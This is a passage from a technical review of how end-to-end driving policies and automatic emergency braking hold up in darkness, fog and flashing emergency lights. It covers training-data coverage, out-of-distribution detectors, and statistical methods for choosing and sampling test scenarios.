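The ratio is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues treat any response to darkness as a fault, since lighting "should not change what a driver does", but careful drivers slow down when they can't see well. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six with lidar, slowed by 8% and kept further from the pedestrian, which seems sensible. A policy that ignores pedestrians can also have a low ratio, even if darkness has little effect on it. For example, movements of 2 cm and 8 cm give the same ratio, 0.25, as movements of 0.2 m and 0.8 m.

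The changes in speed are more worrying, because it is hard to think of a good reason to speed up when the picture gets darker. DiffusionDrive planned to cover 37% more distance in the dark, but it normally planned only half the distance that the human driver covered, so it would still cover only about 70%. SimLingo already planned more than twice the human's distance before it added another 16%.

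The pedestrian had little effect on the plans. Yang and colleagues looked at 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian passed within 1 m of where the pedestrian would be. They counted a response as avoidance if restoring the pedestrian moved the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and increased the clearance by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 cases (1.9%) met both conditions.

This standard for movement is lenient. Braking at a constant deceleration $a$ for $T$ seconds shifts the planned positions by an average of $aT^2/6$, so a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² over 2.5 seconds is enough to meet it. Ordinary braking for a junction is several times stronger.

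This part of the experiment has a possible flaw. In most of the recordings the car was standing still, so Yang and colleagues set the policies' speed input to 4 or 8 m/s. For a policy that also takes in earlier frames, that speed contradicts the images, and the conflict may have weakened its response. This conflict doesn't explain the poor results of the policies that use a single frame.

### A filter is not a night

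The darkening is a mathematical filter. Apart from adding a blue tint and noise, it turns a pixel of brightness $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, into $0.45\,x^{2.2}$. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 falls to about 0.10, and a bright one at 0.9 falls to 0.36. The filter adds no headlamp beams, street lamps or reflections, so no part of the picture gets brighter.

A policy could therefore respond badly to the filter and still cope with a real night, especially if its training data included real nights. It could also handle the filter well but drive badly at night, because the filter produces no glare. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides better images for this test. They show the same scenes on a test site by day and by night, with parked vehicles in the same places and 12 combinations of street lamps and vehicle lights. Running the six policies on those pairs would show how much of the effect comes from the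 filter.

Even with real night images, the test would be open-loop, so it would not show whether a policy that plans too fast in one dark frame corrects itself in the next or keeps speeding up.

The size of the effect also depends on the policy and the measurement. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited real frames in a similar way to test their own driving model. The model's internal description of the scene changed more when they removed the car ahead or inserted a pedestrian than when they changed the light or weather. This seems to contradict *Beyond the Leaderboard*, but the two teams tested different models, and a change in a model's internal description does not necessarily change how the model brakes.

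A blank camera image can also serve as a baseline. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes erasing the object that a model names as the reason for its action, then comparing the change in the plan with the change when the model gets no picture at all. With this comparison, researchers don't have to decide how much a driver should respond to darkness.

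### From Boston to Singapore

Researchers would have to repeat paired tests in every city if a policy's sensitivities differed from one city to the next. To check whether they do, Yang, Huang and colleagues used 88 frames from Boston and 148 from Singapore, where people drive on the left. They wrote down seven predictions based on the Boston frames before calculating any Singapore results. The test covered five policies because NVIDIA had replaced the sixth with a newer version in the meantime.

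Four predictions held. Darkening again moved every policy's plan further than removing the pedestrian did. Ranking the policies by how far they planned to drive gave nearly the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. SimLingo again had the most collisions, and showing it the pedestrian again made little difference.

The fourth success is weaker. Yang and colleagues erased a pedestrian who required no reaction and measured how steady each policy's plan stayed. The rank correlation between the cities was 0.60, exactly the minimum they had set. With five policies, a random order would reach at least 0.60 about one time in six.

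The exact values carried over less well. Only 60% stayed within the ranges measured in Boston, compared with a prediction of more than 70%. Two policies may also have responded to danger slightly more in Singapore than predicted, but 148 frames were too few to tell. A test in one city can therefore suggest which policies are unsteady in the dark, but not how badly they will misjudge streets in another city.

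Ordinary benchmark rankings did not carry over well to scenes with pedestrians. AutoVLA had the best overall score on 783 Singapore scenes but came fifth of six on the 246 of these with a pedestrian near the car's path. DiffusionDriveV2 fell from third to last. The overall score depended mostly on whether the plan stayed within the mapped road, so a model could score well overall despite poor results near pedestrians.

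Paired tests can also require little data. Fourteen frames were enough to establish that darkening affected every policy more than the pedestrian did. Measuring how the policies respond to danger could take hundreds of frames or more, because few recorded scenes contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction.

### Flashing emergency lights

Lighting can also change several times a second, as it does near flashing emergency lights. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied these lights in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They fitted blue and red lights to a Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 seconds with them on. They then ran four widely used object detectors on the video.

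With the lights off, the detectors' confidence in detecting a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. One detector's confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. In recordings from another camera, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate at which a light sensor measured the lights flashing. This match is strong evidence that the flashing caused the fluctuations.

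Feldman and colleagues also made ten recordings at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded to darkness, measuring the lux each time and filming with the emergency lights both off and on. Few experiments test a detector across the range of light between FMVSS 127's daylight and dark tests. Confidence stayed high in the dark with the lights off and in daylight with the lights on, but became unstable when the lights flashed in the dark. With the lights on, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 in the darkest. Varying only the daylight with the emergency lights off, or only the emergency lights at noon, would have missed the problem.

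Brief losses of detection could matter for braking. At 1.3 flashes a second, each cycle lasts 0.77 s. If a car at 60 km/h fails to detect a parked police car for half a cycle, just when it has to start braking, the delay is 0.38 s and the earlier formula gives an impact at about 38 km/h. Feldman and colleagues tried three standard trackers, which follow objects from frame to frame, but none bridged such gaps.

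These experiments did not test braking, however. The cameras came from real driver-assistance products, but the detectors were open-source models trained on general photographs, not the carmakers' own. A production system may use a better detector, a lower confidence threshold or radar. The results also depended on which lights were used. With a set of blue lights, one detector still found the car in 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9, but with the blue and red set its confidence fell below 0.4 in a fifth of frames.

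Some evidence suggests that production cars have the problem too. When Feldman and colleagues sent their findings to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. It did not say which systems, or whether the detector was at fault. Finding out would require driving production cars towards a parked target in the dark, with its emergency lights off and then on, and recording when they brake.

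## How training data on light and weather affects robustness

A policy that fails at dusk may have trained on too few dusk images, or it may have a fault that more dusk images would not fix. To find out which, researchers have to measure what the training data contains, change the data, then train and test the policy again.

### Counting hours and conditions

The simplest measure of training coverage is the amount of data for each condition. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the mix of conditions in driving that the chipmaker NVIDIA recorded in more than ten countries. About 84% of the driving took place by day, 9% at night and 7% at twilight. Roads were dry for 70% of the time, wet for 25% and covered in snow or ice for 5%. The largest training set, 8,192 hours, therefore has about 570 hours of twilight. If snow and ice were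 equally common at all times of day, only about 29 of those hours would be on snowy or icy roads, and the smallest set, 16 hours, would have less than four minutes of such driving.

Such counts depend on where the categories begin and end. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats each combination of light, weather, road type and other conditions as a separate category. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI safety in road vehicles, requires well-defined coverage but leaves the category boundaries to other standards or to expert judgement. A single "night" category would include both unlit lanes below 0.2 lux and shopping streets at 30 lux, so a high count could hide a lack of either.

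Finer categories can still miss combinations of light and weather. The dataset in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) divides conditions into direct sunlight, low light, no light, fog, rain and snow. These six conditions across four kinds of route, plus one extra daylight set, make 25 categories. But each category specifies either light or weather, so none covers fog in low light.

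*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two metrics that help with this problem. One measures how much of the operational design domain the recordings cover, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving fits the list of categories. If many recordings fit no category, the list is incomplete.

The labels can also be wrong. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) considers adding weather labels from historical records, but warns that these come from meteorological models and may not match the weather the vehicle met. Measuring the visual properties of the images avoids this problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) records the brightness, contrast and clearness of each image, along with its labels, and relates them to the failures of an object detector. One of its example failures occurred in an image labelled clear weather, motorway and daytime, which would seem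 easy from a count of conditions.

### Distance in a network's features

A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and computes its output from them. Researchers can therefore measure how unfamiliar an image is to a particular network by how far its features are from those of the training images. Halving the brightness of an image changes every pixel, but if the features barely change, the policy will probably act as before.

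A small distance doesn't prove that the policy is safe. If a network can't distinguish a pedestrian in dark clothes from the road behind, it gives images with and without the pedestrian almost the same features. The distance for the image with the pedestrian can then be small too, and the policy doesn't brake.

Storing the features of every training image would take a lot of memory. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that avoids this. A small network learns to reproduce the output of another network with fixed random weights, using only features from successful runs. Because it wasn't trained on other features, it usually reproduces the output less well for unfamiliar inputs, and the size of the mismatch serves as the distance.

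### Detectors for unfamiliar input

A detector can make this comparison while the car drives and raise an alarm. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tested the idea on emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. A network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a learned controller braked from starting speeds of 90 to 100 km/h. The network had trained only in light rain (0 to 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale). In one run with heavier rain, its estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

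Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors that score how strange each image is. One was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Its score was the rebuilding error, which should be larger for unfamiliar images. The other was a network that had learned to place the features of training images close to a central point, and its score was the squared distance from that point. Each detector compared a new score with those of 2,040 other images in light rain:

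$$p = \frac{\text{number of these images with a score at least as high}}{2040}$$

A value of 0.01 means that only about 20 of the 2,040 images were as strange as the one being tested. A single road sign could produce a low value, so the alarm required many low values together.

The detectors raised an alarm in all 92 runs where the rain went above 20, and at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was between 0.6 and 1.04 s, depending on the settings, and a car at 95 km/h travels about 26 m in one second. Cai and Koutsoukos appear to have chosen the alarm thresholds using the same 200 runs, which would make the results look better than they would on new runs. The simulated rain changed the picture but not the grip of the tyres.

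An alarm means the input is unfamiliar, not that the car is about to crash. In a second experiment, lines painted on the simulated road misled a steering policy. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. A braking system that switched itself off at every alarm would often do so needlessly.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a powerful autoencoder can rebuild even unfamiliar inputs accurately and so fail to flag them. An alternative is to train several networks on different samples of the data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the data contains few similar inputs. *InFeR* (2025) builds the detector into a navigation policy. On 180 runs, half of which ended in failure, it outperformed separate detectors, including autoencoders.

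*Forecasting the Past* (2026) scores each input by the gradient of the network's last layer, roughly how much training on that input would change the layer. In simulated driving at an intersection, this score ranked a collision run above a normal one 96.1% of the time, compared with 64.3% for an autoencoder and 50% for chance. In the merging scenario, both methods reached 99.9%. The inputs were vehicle movements, so the result may not hold for camera images in fog.

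None of these methods has fully replaced the 2020 approach. The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* found that many researchers still use autoencoders to monitor systems in operation.

### Training by day and driving at night

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving policies on dry rural roads on summer days, then tested them in closed loop under other conditions. Their simulator builds its images from real recordings. Changing only day to night reduced performance by about 31%, as much as moving from rural to city roads. Moderate rain reduced it by about 7%.

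More driving data helped a little. A policy with a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to each other, succeeded in 52.4% of unfamiliar conditions after training on 5 recorded drives and 57.2% after 14, though Mallak and Maalouf's abstract gives a larger gain of 11.8 points. Mixing several environments in the training data raised success in unfamiliar urban conditions from 60.6% to 70.1%, but slightly lowered it in familiar ones. Mallak and Maalouf also found that some exposure to hard conditions could substitute for more data.

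The largest gain came from pretrained features. When the transformer used features from DINO, a network already trained on a broad collection of images, success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 57.2% to 84.0%. Features from a larger model, BLIP-2, raised it to 88.5%, but BLIP-2 took almost 2.4 s per image, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 39 m. The pretraining images probably included night scenes and snow, so perhaps only the part of the policy that steers had not been trained on these conditions.

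Mallak and Maalouf divided time of day into only day and night, so their results don't cover dusk. Ghalan and colleagues tested low sun as well as fog and night, on a simulated motorway. Their steering network trained in clear conditions failed in all three, while the networks trained in mixed conditions stayed in their lane.

### An indoor robot in low light

In *eNavi*, Ramesh, Chanda and colleagues (2026) used behaviour cloning to train policies that make a small wheeled robot follow a person indoors. The robot carried an ordinary camera and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. Event cameras work across a very wide range of light, so one might expect them to help in the dark.

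The table shows the average error of policies trained in normal light on three routes. The error combines forward speed and turning rate, and lower is better.

| Camera | Normal light | Low light | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0463 | 0.0514 | 11% |
| Event | 0.0305 | 0.0534 | 75% |
| Both | 0.0335 | 0.0467 | 39% |

These figures don't support the claim in Ramesh and colleagues' abstract that policies with only the ordinary camera fail in unseen low light. Those policies' error rose the least. Even that 11% increase may come from an arithmetic slip, because the separate errors for speed and turning in normal light average 0.0513, not 0.0463. With that correction, low light made no difference to their error. Using both cameras gave the lowest error in low light, by about 9%. On a single simple route, low light hardly affected the policies with the ordinary camera alone or with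 both cameras.

This was an open-loop test, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have lost the person it was following.

### A robot arm and an adjusting camera

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) tested four policies on a real robot arm. Each had trained on the same 50 demonstrations of putting a green ball in a basket, recorded at about 500 lux. Cowling ran each policy ten times at about 519 lux and ten times at about 45 lux. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 runs in the brighter light and 19 of 40 in the dimmer light, and no policy's count changed by more than one.

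With so few runs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the overall change in success rate runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. For single policies, the intervals extend about 40 points in either direction. If darkness had cut one policy's success rate from 70% to 40%, ten runs at each light level would have detected the drop only about 12% of the time. Cowling also accidentally repeated one set of ten runs. The policy succeeded seven times in each set, but the results matched at only six of the ten ball positions.

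The dimmer light may have changed so little because the policies never received a dark image. Although the room had less than a tenth of the light, the average brightness of the recorded images fell by only 3% on the front camera and 19% on the wrist camera. Both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, which probably made up most of the difference, but Cowling did not repeat the test with a fixed exposure to confirm this.

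A camera on a car at night can't compensate as easily. Cowling's "low" light of 45 lux is brighter than most street lighting. A camera that needs an exposure of one millisecond at 2,000 lux would need ten seconds at 0.2 lux to collect the same light. Long exposures blur the image, since a car at 60 km/h moves more than half a metre in a thirtieth of a second. So where headlamps don't reach, the camera has to amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies noise. A single exposure may also be too long for oncoming headlamps and too short for a pedestrian in the shadows beside them.

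This difference also helps reconcile Cowling's result with that of Yang and colleagues, who darkened photographs from Boston and Singapore after the camera had taken them. Exposure control could not compensate for the darkening, and the driving plans changed considerably. Cowling recommends fixing the exposure to test a policy's own robustness. In a test of a whole car, the exposure control should stay on because it is part of the system, but testers should compare the resulting images with the training data instead of relying on lux.

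### Learned braking from fleet data

Wang and colleagues trained Li Auto's learned AEB on much more data than any of these experiments used. People had labelled only 10,000 short events, which gave about a million three-second windows. A fifth of those windows needed braking. The other windows, up to a billion from customers' cars, had no labels.

A "teacher" network labelled this data, and a "student" network learned from those labels. After each step, the training procedure tested the student on the human-labelled events and adjusted the teacher to improve the student's results. As safeguards, Wang and colleagues then removed about 70,000 of the teacher's labelled examples that a trial network had misclassified, since people often disagree about borderline cases, and rejected a label when the teacher was over 90% confident that the car should brake but the time to collision was above 10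 s.

They tested the system on 2,000 replayed accidents and 6,000 safe but misleading scenes. For each accident, the safety score gives full credit if the car avoids the collision and otherwise partial credit for the share of its speed it loses before impact. The comfort score falls when the car slows needlessly. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the results with 100 million unlabelled windows.

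| Method | Safety score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Human-labelled data only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Unlabelled data, no safeguards | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Unlabelled data, all safeguards | 67.8 | 97.7 |

Without the safeguards, the extra data prevented or softened more collisions but also caused more needless braking. With the safeguards, both scores improved. The safety score doesn't show how many emergencies the system missed, because one avoided crash can count as much as several softened ones. The choice of test accidents may also favour the new system, because if the cars that crashed already had the rule-based AEB, the test set consists largely of cases in which the rules had failed.

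Wang and colleagues reviewed every trigger from the first 10 million km on the road, driven in shadow mode, and found more than 100 justified triggers for each false one. This ratio doesn't count emergencies in which the system failed to trigger. The fleet then drove over a billion km in six months with braking enabled, and the distance per accident was 35% longer than with the rule-only system. This is strong evidence of a benefit in ordinary use, though they don't explain how they matched the cars, roads and seasons in the comparison.

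They also write that the system works well across diverse lighting and weather, but they support this only with example pictures and don't report separate scores for different light or weather. Separate scores would matter because, if the perception software fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk, the braking network can't respond to that pedestrian, however many windows it trained on.

### Adding data where a policy fails

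A developer without a large fleet can look for a policy's failures and create training data for them. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. They rebuilt real street recordings in 3D, inserted a vehicle and a pedestrian, and calculated how an expert would drive. After each round of training, they measured how often the policy failed at four levels of difficulty and made more examples for the levels where it failed most often.

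After five rounds, the share of predicted paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 26% to 58% for AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive, another driving model. Luo and colleagues measured this on a test set they had not used for any decision during training.

The 20 scenes in the sealed set come from different recordings than the 20 development scenes and the 100 training scenes. However, the sealed and development sets share the same layout, four levels of difficulty with 50 cases each, proportion of children and rules for the expert. Their pedestrian and vehicle models also come from one library. Eight models supply all 40 child pedestrians in each set, and 47 models supply 171 of the 200 parked vehicles in the sealed set. The gains therefore show that the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar streets, but not that it would help with a cyclist, a different obstacle or poorer light.

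The expert always slowed to 14 km/h before passing the parked vehicle, and the policies improved mostly by copying this rather than by learning emergency braking. Clear braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 9% to 12% of cases for AutoVLA and from 5% to 19% for ReCogDrive. Slowing down early is sensible, but it helps only when the policy detects that something might be hiding a pedestrian.

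Creating training data for the worst failures worked better than spreading it evenly. With equal amounts of training, ReCogDrive avoided the pedestrian in 75% of predictions with the targeted data and 69% with the evenly spread data. The 95% interval for the 75% figure, 71.5% to 78.7%, accounts for the choice of test scenes but not for chance differences between training runs.

The choice of test mattered more. After the extra training, AutoVLA's open-loop score more than doubled, but it hit the pedestrian in 75% of closed-loop simulation runs, up from 36%. Two further rounds of training with a form of DAgger reduced the collision rate to 12%.

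Luo and colleagues then tried ReCogDrive in a real van with a pedestrian dummy. It passed safely in one of five runs before the extra training and in four of five after the open-loop rounds. If the training made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in ten. The version that did best in closed-loop simulation passed safely in two of five runs.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, searched for manoeuvres by other vehicles that would make a particular driving model crash. They computed a safe escape from each manoeuvre and rendered 50 of the resulting scenes as video. Training on these scenes cut the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for the SparseDrive model and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive.

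Their test differed more from the training data than Luo and colleagues' test did, because it used images made by a different method and scenarios that did not come from the search. But the benefit was partly specific to the model the scenes were made for. Training DiffusionDrive on the scenes made for SparseDrive lowered its collision rate only to 30.8%, so a developer may need to repeat the search after replacing a model.

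In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, the model had detected the other vehicle and still drove into it, so collecting more images of darkness to improve perception would not have fixed most of these failures.

### Synthetic night and fog

Real fog is rare and hard to schedule, so developers can add it to clear images instead. The standard formula for the brightness of a pixel in daytime fog is

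$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

where $J$ is the pixel's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. With a visibility of 50 m, $\beta$ is about 0.06 per metre. A pedestrian 40 m away then keeps only 9% of their contrast with the background, while one at 20 m keeps 30%. The developer needs to know the distance to every object in the image, which lidar or a simulator can supply.

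The formula is much less accurate at night because headlamps light up fog near the car more than fog further away, so $A$ is no longer constant. Synthetic darkness is also inaccurate if it only dims the picture. A policy trained on inaccurate synthetic images may learn to recognise their flaws instead of real fog or darkness.

Simulators can add headlamps and street lamps, but testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in can't show whether the images are realistic. Ghalan and colleagues' steering networks, trained on mixed data, handled fog, but it came from the same simulator as their training fog. A more convincing test would be to train a policy on synthetic fog and then drive it in real fog or in artificial fog, such as ADAC's hall can produce.

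### The cost in ordinary driving

Extra training on rare conditions can make a policy worse in common ones. When Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive for four rounds without its original data, its error on ordinary driving rose by 41%. With half the training data drawn from the original set, the error rose by only 4%, and the policy still avoided the pedestrian in 77% of predictions, compared with 80% without the original data. Seyam and colleagues also mixed in ordinary driving, and their models' collision rates in those conditions did not rise, but SparseDrive's planned path was slightly further from the human driver's.

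A policy can also appear to improve by becoming too cautious. Luo and colleagues paired each pedestrian scene with an otherwise identical one without a pedestrian. When they left the empty scenes out of training, ReCogDrive avoided the pedestrian in 94% of predictions, but on empty streets it planned to cover only 22% of the expert's distance. Developers who add night or fog images need similar controls, including night and fog scenes in which the right response is to keep driving.

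### Whether broad data is enough

One view is that enough varied data will largely make driving policies robust to light and weather. The best evidence is the gains from pretrained features, because those features were learned from images that nobody had chosen for this driving task. Results from Li Auto's fleet also support this view. Developers wouldn't need to list every combination of light and weather, since a large enough fleet would eventually encounter them all.

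The opposing view is that more data reduces the average error while leaving gaps in rare conditions, or creating new ones. The average can hide these gaps. For example, if a policy's error starts out the same in all light, then halves by day but doesn't change at night or twilight, its average error over NVIDIA's mix of driving still falls by 42%. Naumann and colleagues kept this mix the same in all their datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and chose not to analyse which part of the data helped most.

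Collecting data on rare conditions by driving more also takes many hours. The 8,192-hour set has about 6,900 hours of daytime driving and 740 hours at night. To get 6,900 hours at night with the same share of night driving, NVIDIA would have to record more than 76,000 hours in total. Sending cars out only at night would take about 6,100 extra hours.

The evidence favours using broad data and pretrained features while also deliberately collecting data on rare conditions and scoring those conditions separately. The broad approach improves average performance by more than developers could achieve by fixing failures one at a time. However, these studies don't show that it prevents weaknesses at light levels between daylight and darkness, because none of them trained a policy on those two extremes and then measured its driving at several levels in between. A developer could check this by removing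 all street-lit driving from a small and a large dataset, training a policy on each, and testing both from 0.2 to 2,000 lux. If only the policy trained on the smaller dataset drove worse at around 20 lux, the broader data would have made up for the missing street-lit driving.

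## Choosing test conditions by sampling and search

Testing an AEB system at five levels each of speed, light, rain, and the pedestrian's clothing, walking pace and starting position would involve 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing them all would take one track about 325 eight-hour days, and a seventh condition, also at five levels, would multiply that by five. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers for *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and call the number of possible driving scenarios "virtually infinite". Testers have to choose a few, and what they can conclude from finding no failures depends on how they chose.

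### Grids and pairs

A full grid tests every combination of the chosen levels, so it covers every interaction between them. If the car passes all 15,625 tests, it has passed once at each combination. To conclude anything about 15 lux from tests at 10 and 20 lux, the tester also needs an assumption, such as a limit on how fast the policy's error can change.

A much smaller plan covers every pair of settings. Each condition has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. Let $a$ be the level of speed and $b$ the level of light. The plan includes all 25 combinations of $a$ and $b$, and the levels of the other four conditions are the remainders when $a+b$, $a+2b$, $a+3b$ and $a+4b$ are divided by 5. For example, $a=2$ and $b=3$ give these four conditions levels 0, 3, 1 and 4. The levels of any two of the six conditions determine $a$ and $b$, so each pair of settings appears in exactly one test.

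If all 25 tests pass, no pair of the tested settings causes a failure every time it occurs. The tests can easily miss a failure that needs three settings together, because they include only 500 of the 2,500 possible sets of three. ADAC saw such a failure when the Mercedes CLA released its brakes as a pedestrian crossed in rain and light fog. Covering every set of three takes at least 125 tests, and even those would probably miss a failure that happens only occasionally.

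### Random tests and the 3/n rule

Random sampling draws each test from the conditions in the proportions in which they occur in use. If the policy fails in a fraction $p$ of such tests, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

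Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because a surgeon with no complications so far may have done only a few operations. They give it for $n$ above 30. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%.

Random sampling gives the same 1% limit from 300 tests however many conditions vary, whereas a grid becomes too large to run as conditions are added. But the limit applies to the average failure rate over all use, and the failures could all occur in one condition. If the 300 tests followed the mix in NVIDIA's recordings, where 7% of driving was at twilight, only 21 would be at twilight, and the limit for twilight alone would be 13%.

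The rule holds only for the conditions that were tested. After 300 clean runs on a dry track at noon, the 1% limit applies only to dry tracks at noon. The runs must also be independent, and 300 runs towards the same mannequin in the same shirt are closer to repeats of one test than to 300 separate tests.

### Billions of test kilometres

Fatal crashes are so rare that, by the same reasoning, testing would require enormous distances. A much-quoted estimate for self-driving cars on German motorways is 6.62 billion km. It uses the human rate of one fatal crash per 662 million km as its benchmark and assumes that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate.

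Over 6.62 billion km, human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average. An equally safe system would have five or fewer about 7% of the time, and four or fewer about 3% of the time. About five crashes would therefore be reasonable evidence, near the usual 5% standard, that the system is safer than human drivers. The estimate also assumes that the system is twice as safe, in which case it would average five crashes and have roughly an even chance of passing.

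A developer who counted on having no fatal crashes would need to test over only three times 662 million km, or about 2 billion km. But a system twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none only 22% of the time. The longer test gives a good system a better chance of passing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an even higher estimate of over 11 billion miles (about 18 billion km), which allows for an 80% chance of success.

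Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test km, about half a percent of 6.62 billion, before it released one generation of its E-Class. Li Auto's fleet, which covered over a billion km in six months, could reach the full distance in a little over three years. But those were customers' cars, so the evidence would come long after the system went on sale. A substantial software update would also restart the count.

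### Testing rare conditions more often

Most random tests fall in ordinary conditions. Importance sampling draws hard conditions more often and then corrects for this by weighting the results. If condition $x$ has frequency $p(x)$ in use and $q(x)$ in the tests, each failure there counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure:

$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

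Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 involves reflective clothing on an unlit road. A tester devotes half of 1,000 tests to such encounters. The policy fails 50 of those 500 tests and none of the others. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is one in 10,000. A thousand random tests would include about one such encounter, and nine times out of ten the policy would pass them all.

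The weights are only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of real traffic. If reflective clothing on unlit roads is ten times as common as the tester believes, the real failure rate is about ten times the estimate. Even if the policy had passed all 1,000 tests, its failure rate in ordinary encounters, which make up 99.9% of use, could still be as high as 0.6%, because only 500 of the tests covered them. The upper limit on the overall failure rate would then be no lower than after passing 500 random tests, unless the tester had some other reason to think ordinary encounters safe.

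Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester might estimate how often the car comes within 2 m of a pedestrian, how often those passes come within 1 m, and how often the passes within 1 m end in contact. If each share is 10%, the collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and a few hundred runs at each stage can measure it. If 300 independent runs at the last stage all ended without contact, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1% for the last share and about 0.01% for the collision rate. The method works less well when a detector misses a pedestrian completely, because there may be no series of near misses before that failure.

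### Searching for failures

Search uses the result of each test to choose the next. A genetic algorithm, for instance, starts with random scenarios in a simulator and scores each by how close the car came to a crash, measured, for example, by the shortest time to collision. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios and combines them, perhaps taking the car's speed from one and the pedestrian's starting point from another. It then runs and scores the new scenarios, and repeats the process. To choose another vehicle's movements moment by moment, testers often use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which movements bring the car closest to a crash.

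A single failure found by search proves that the simulated system can fail. If the search finds none, the tester can conclude only that this search, with this score and number of runs, found none. The tester can't report a failure rate, because the search didn't sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use.

The number of failures does not indicate the failure rate either. Li and colleagues report that 52 of 330 scenarios generated by one tool, DoppelTest, ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were meaningfully different, and the rest varied in details that did not affect how the car should drive.

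### A search checked against the full grid

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) ran a complete grid of tests in the CARLA simulator and then worked out what a search would have missed. They tested a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller, G-Maneuver, follows a schedule of steering and pedal commands developed through repeated trials. Its reported success rate in its training conditions was 90.11%.

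The grid of 1,152 runs varied the weather, the time of day, the wait before the start, the length of the follow-up, and two controller settings, which were the reverse speed at which the car starts to turn and the heading at which it starts to straighten up. A run was acceptable if the car came within 10 degrees of a 180-degree turn and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 195 runs (16.9%) met these criteria.

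Across the twelve combinations of reverse speed and heading, the share of acceptable runs ranged from 0% to 56.2%, and six combinations had none. The effect of heading depended on speed. At 6 m/s, 43.8% of runs were acceptable with a heading of 75 degrees, but straightening up later never worked. At 10 m/s, straightening up later helped. An engineer who started at 6 m/s and 75 degrees and tested one setting at a time would therefore have ruled out some of the best combinations.

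The fall from 90% to 17% overstates the effect of unfamiliar roads, partly because the tests also varied the controller's settings, which a car on sale would normally keep fixed. All 288 runs with the shortest wait also failed, probably because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. Without them, the acceptance rate is 22.6%. The results were almost the same by day and night, but the controller used no camera, so they don't show how light affects a learned policy.

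Chandra Shekar and colleagues then ran a search using the stored results. The search tests every combination of the lowest and highest levels, narrows down the boundary between a pass and a fail on the same line, tests some points in the middle, and then tests the neighbours of every acceptable point. Using 631 of the 1,152 runs, it found 181 of the 195 acceptable runs. The 14 it missed were in two small groups, at reverse speeds of 14 and 18 m/s.

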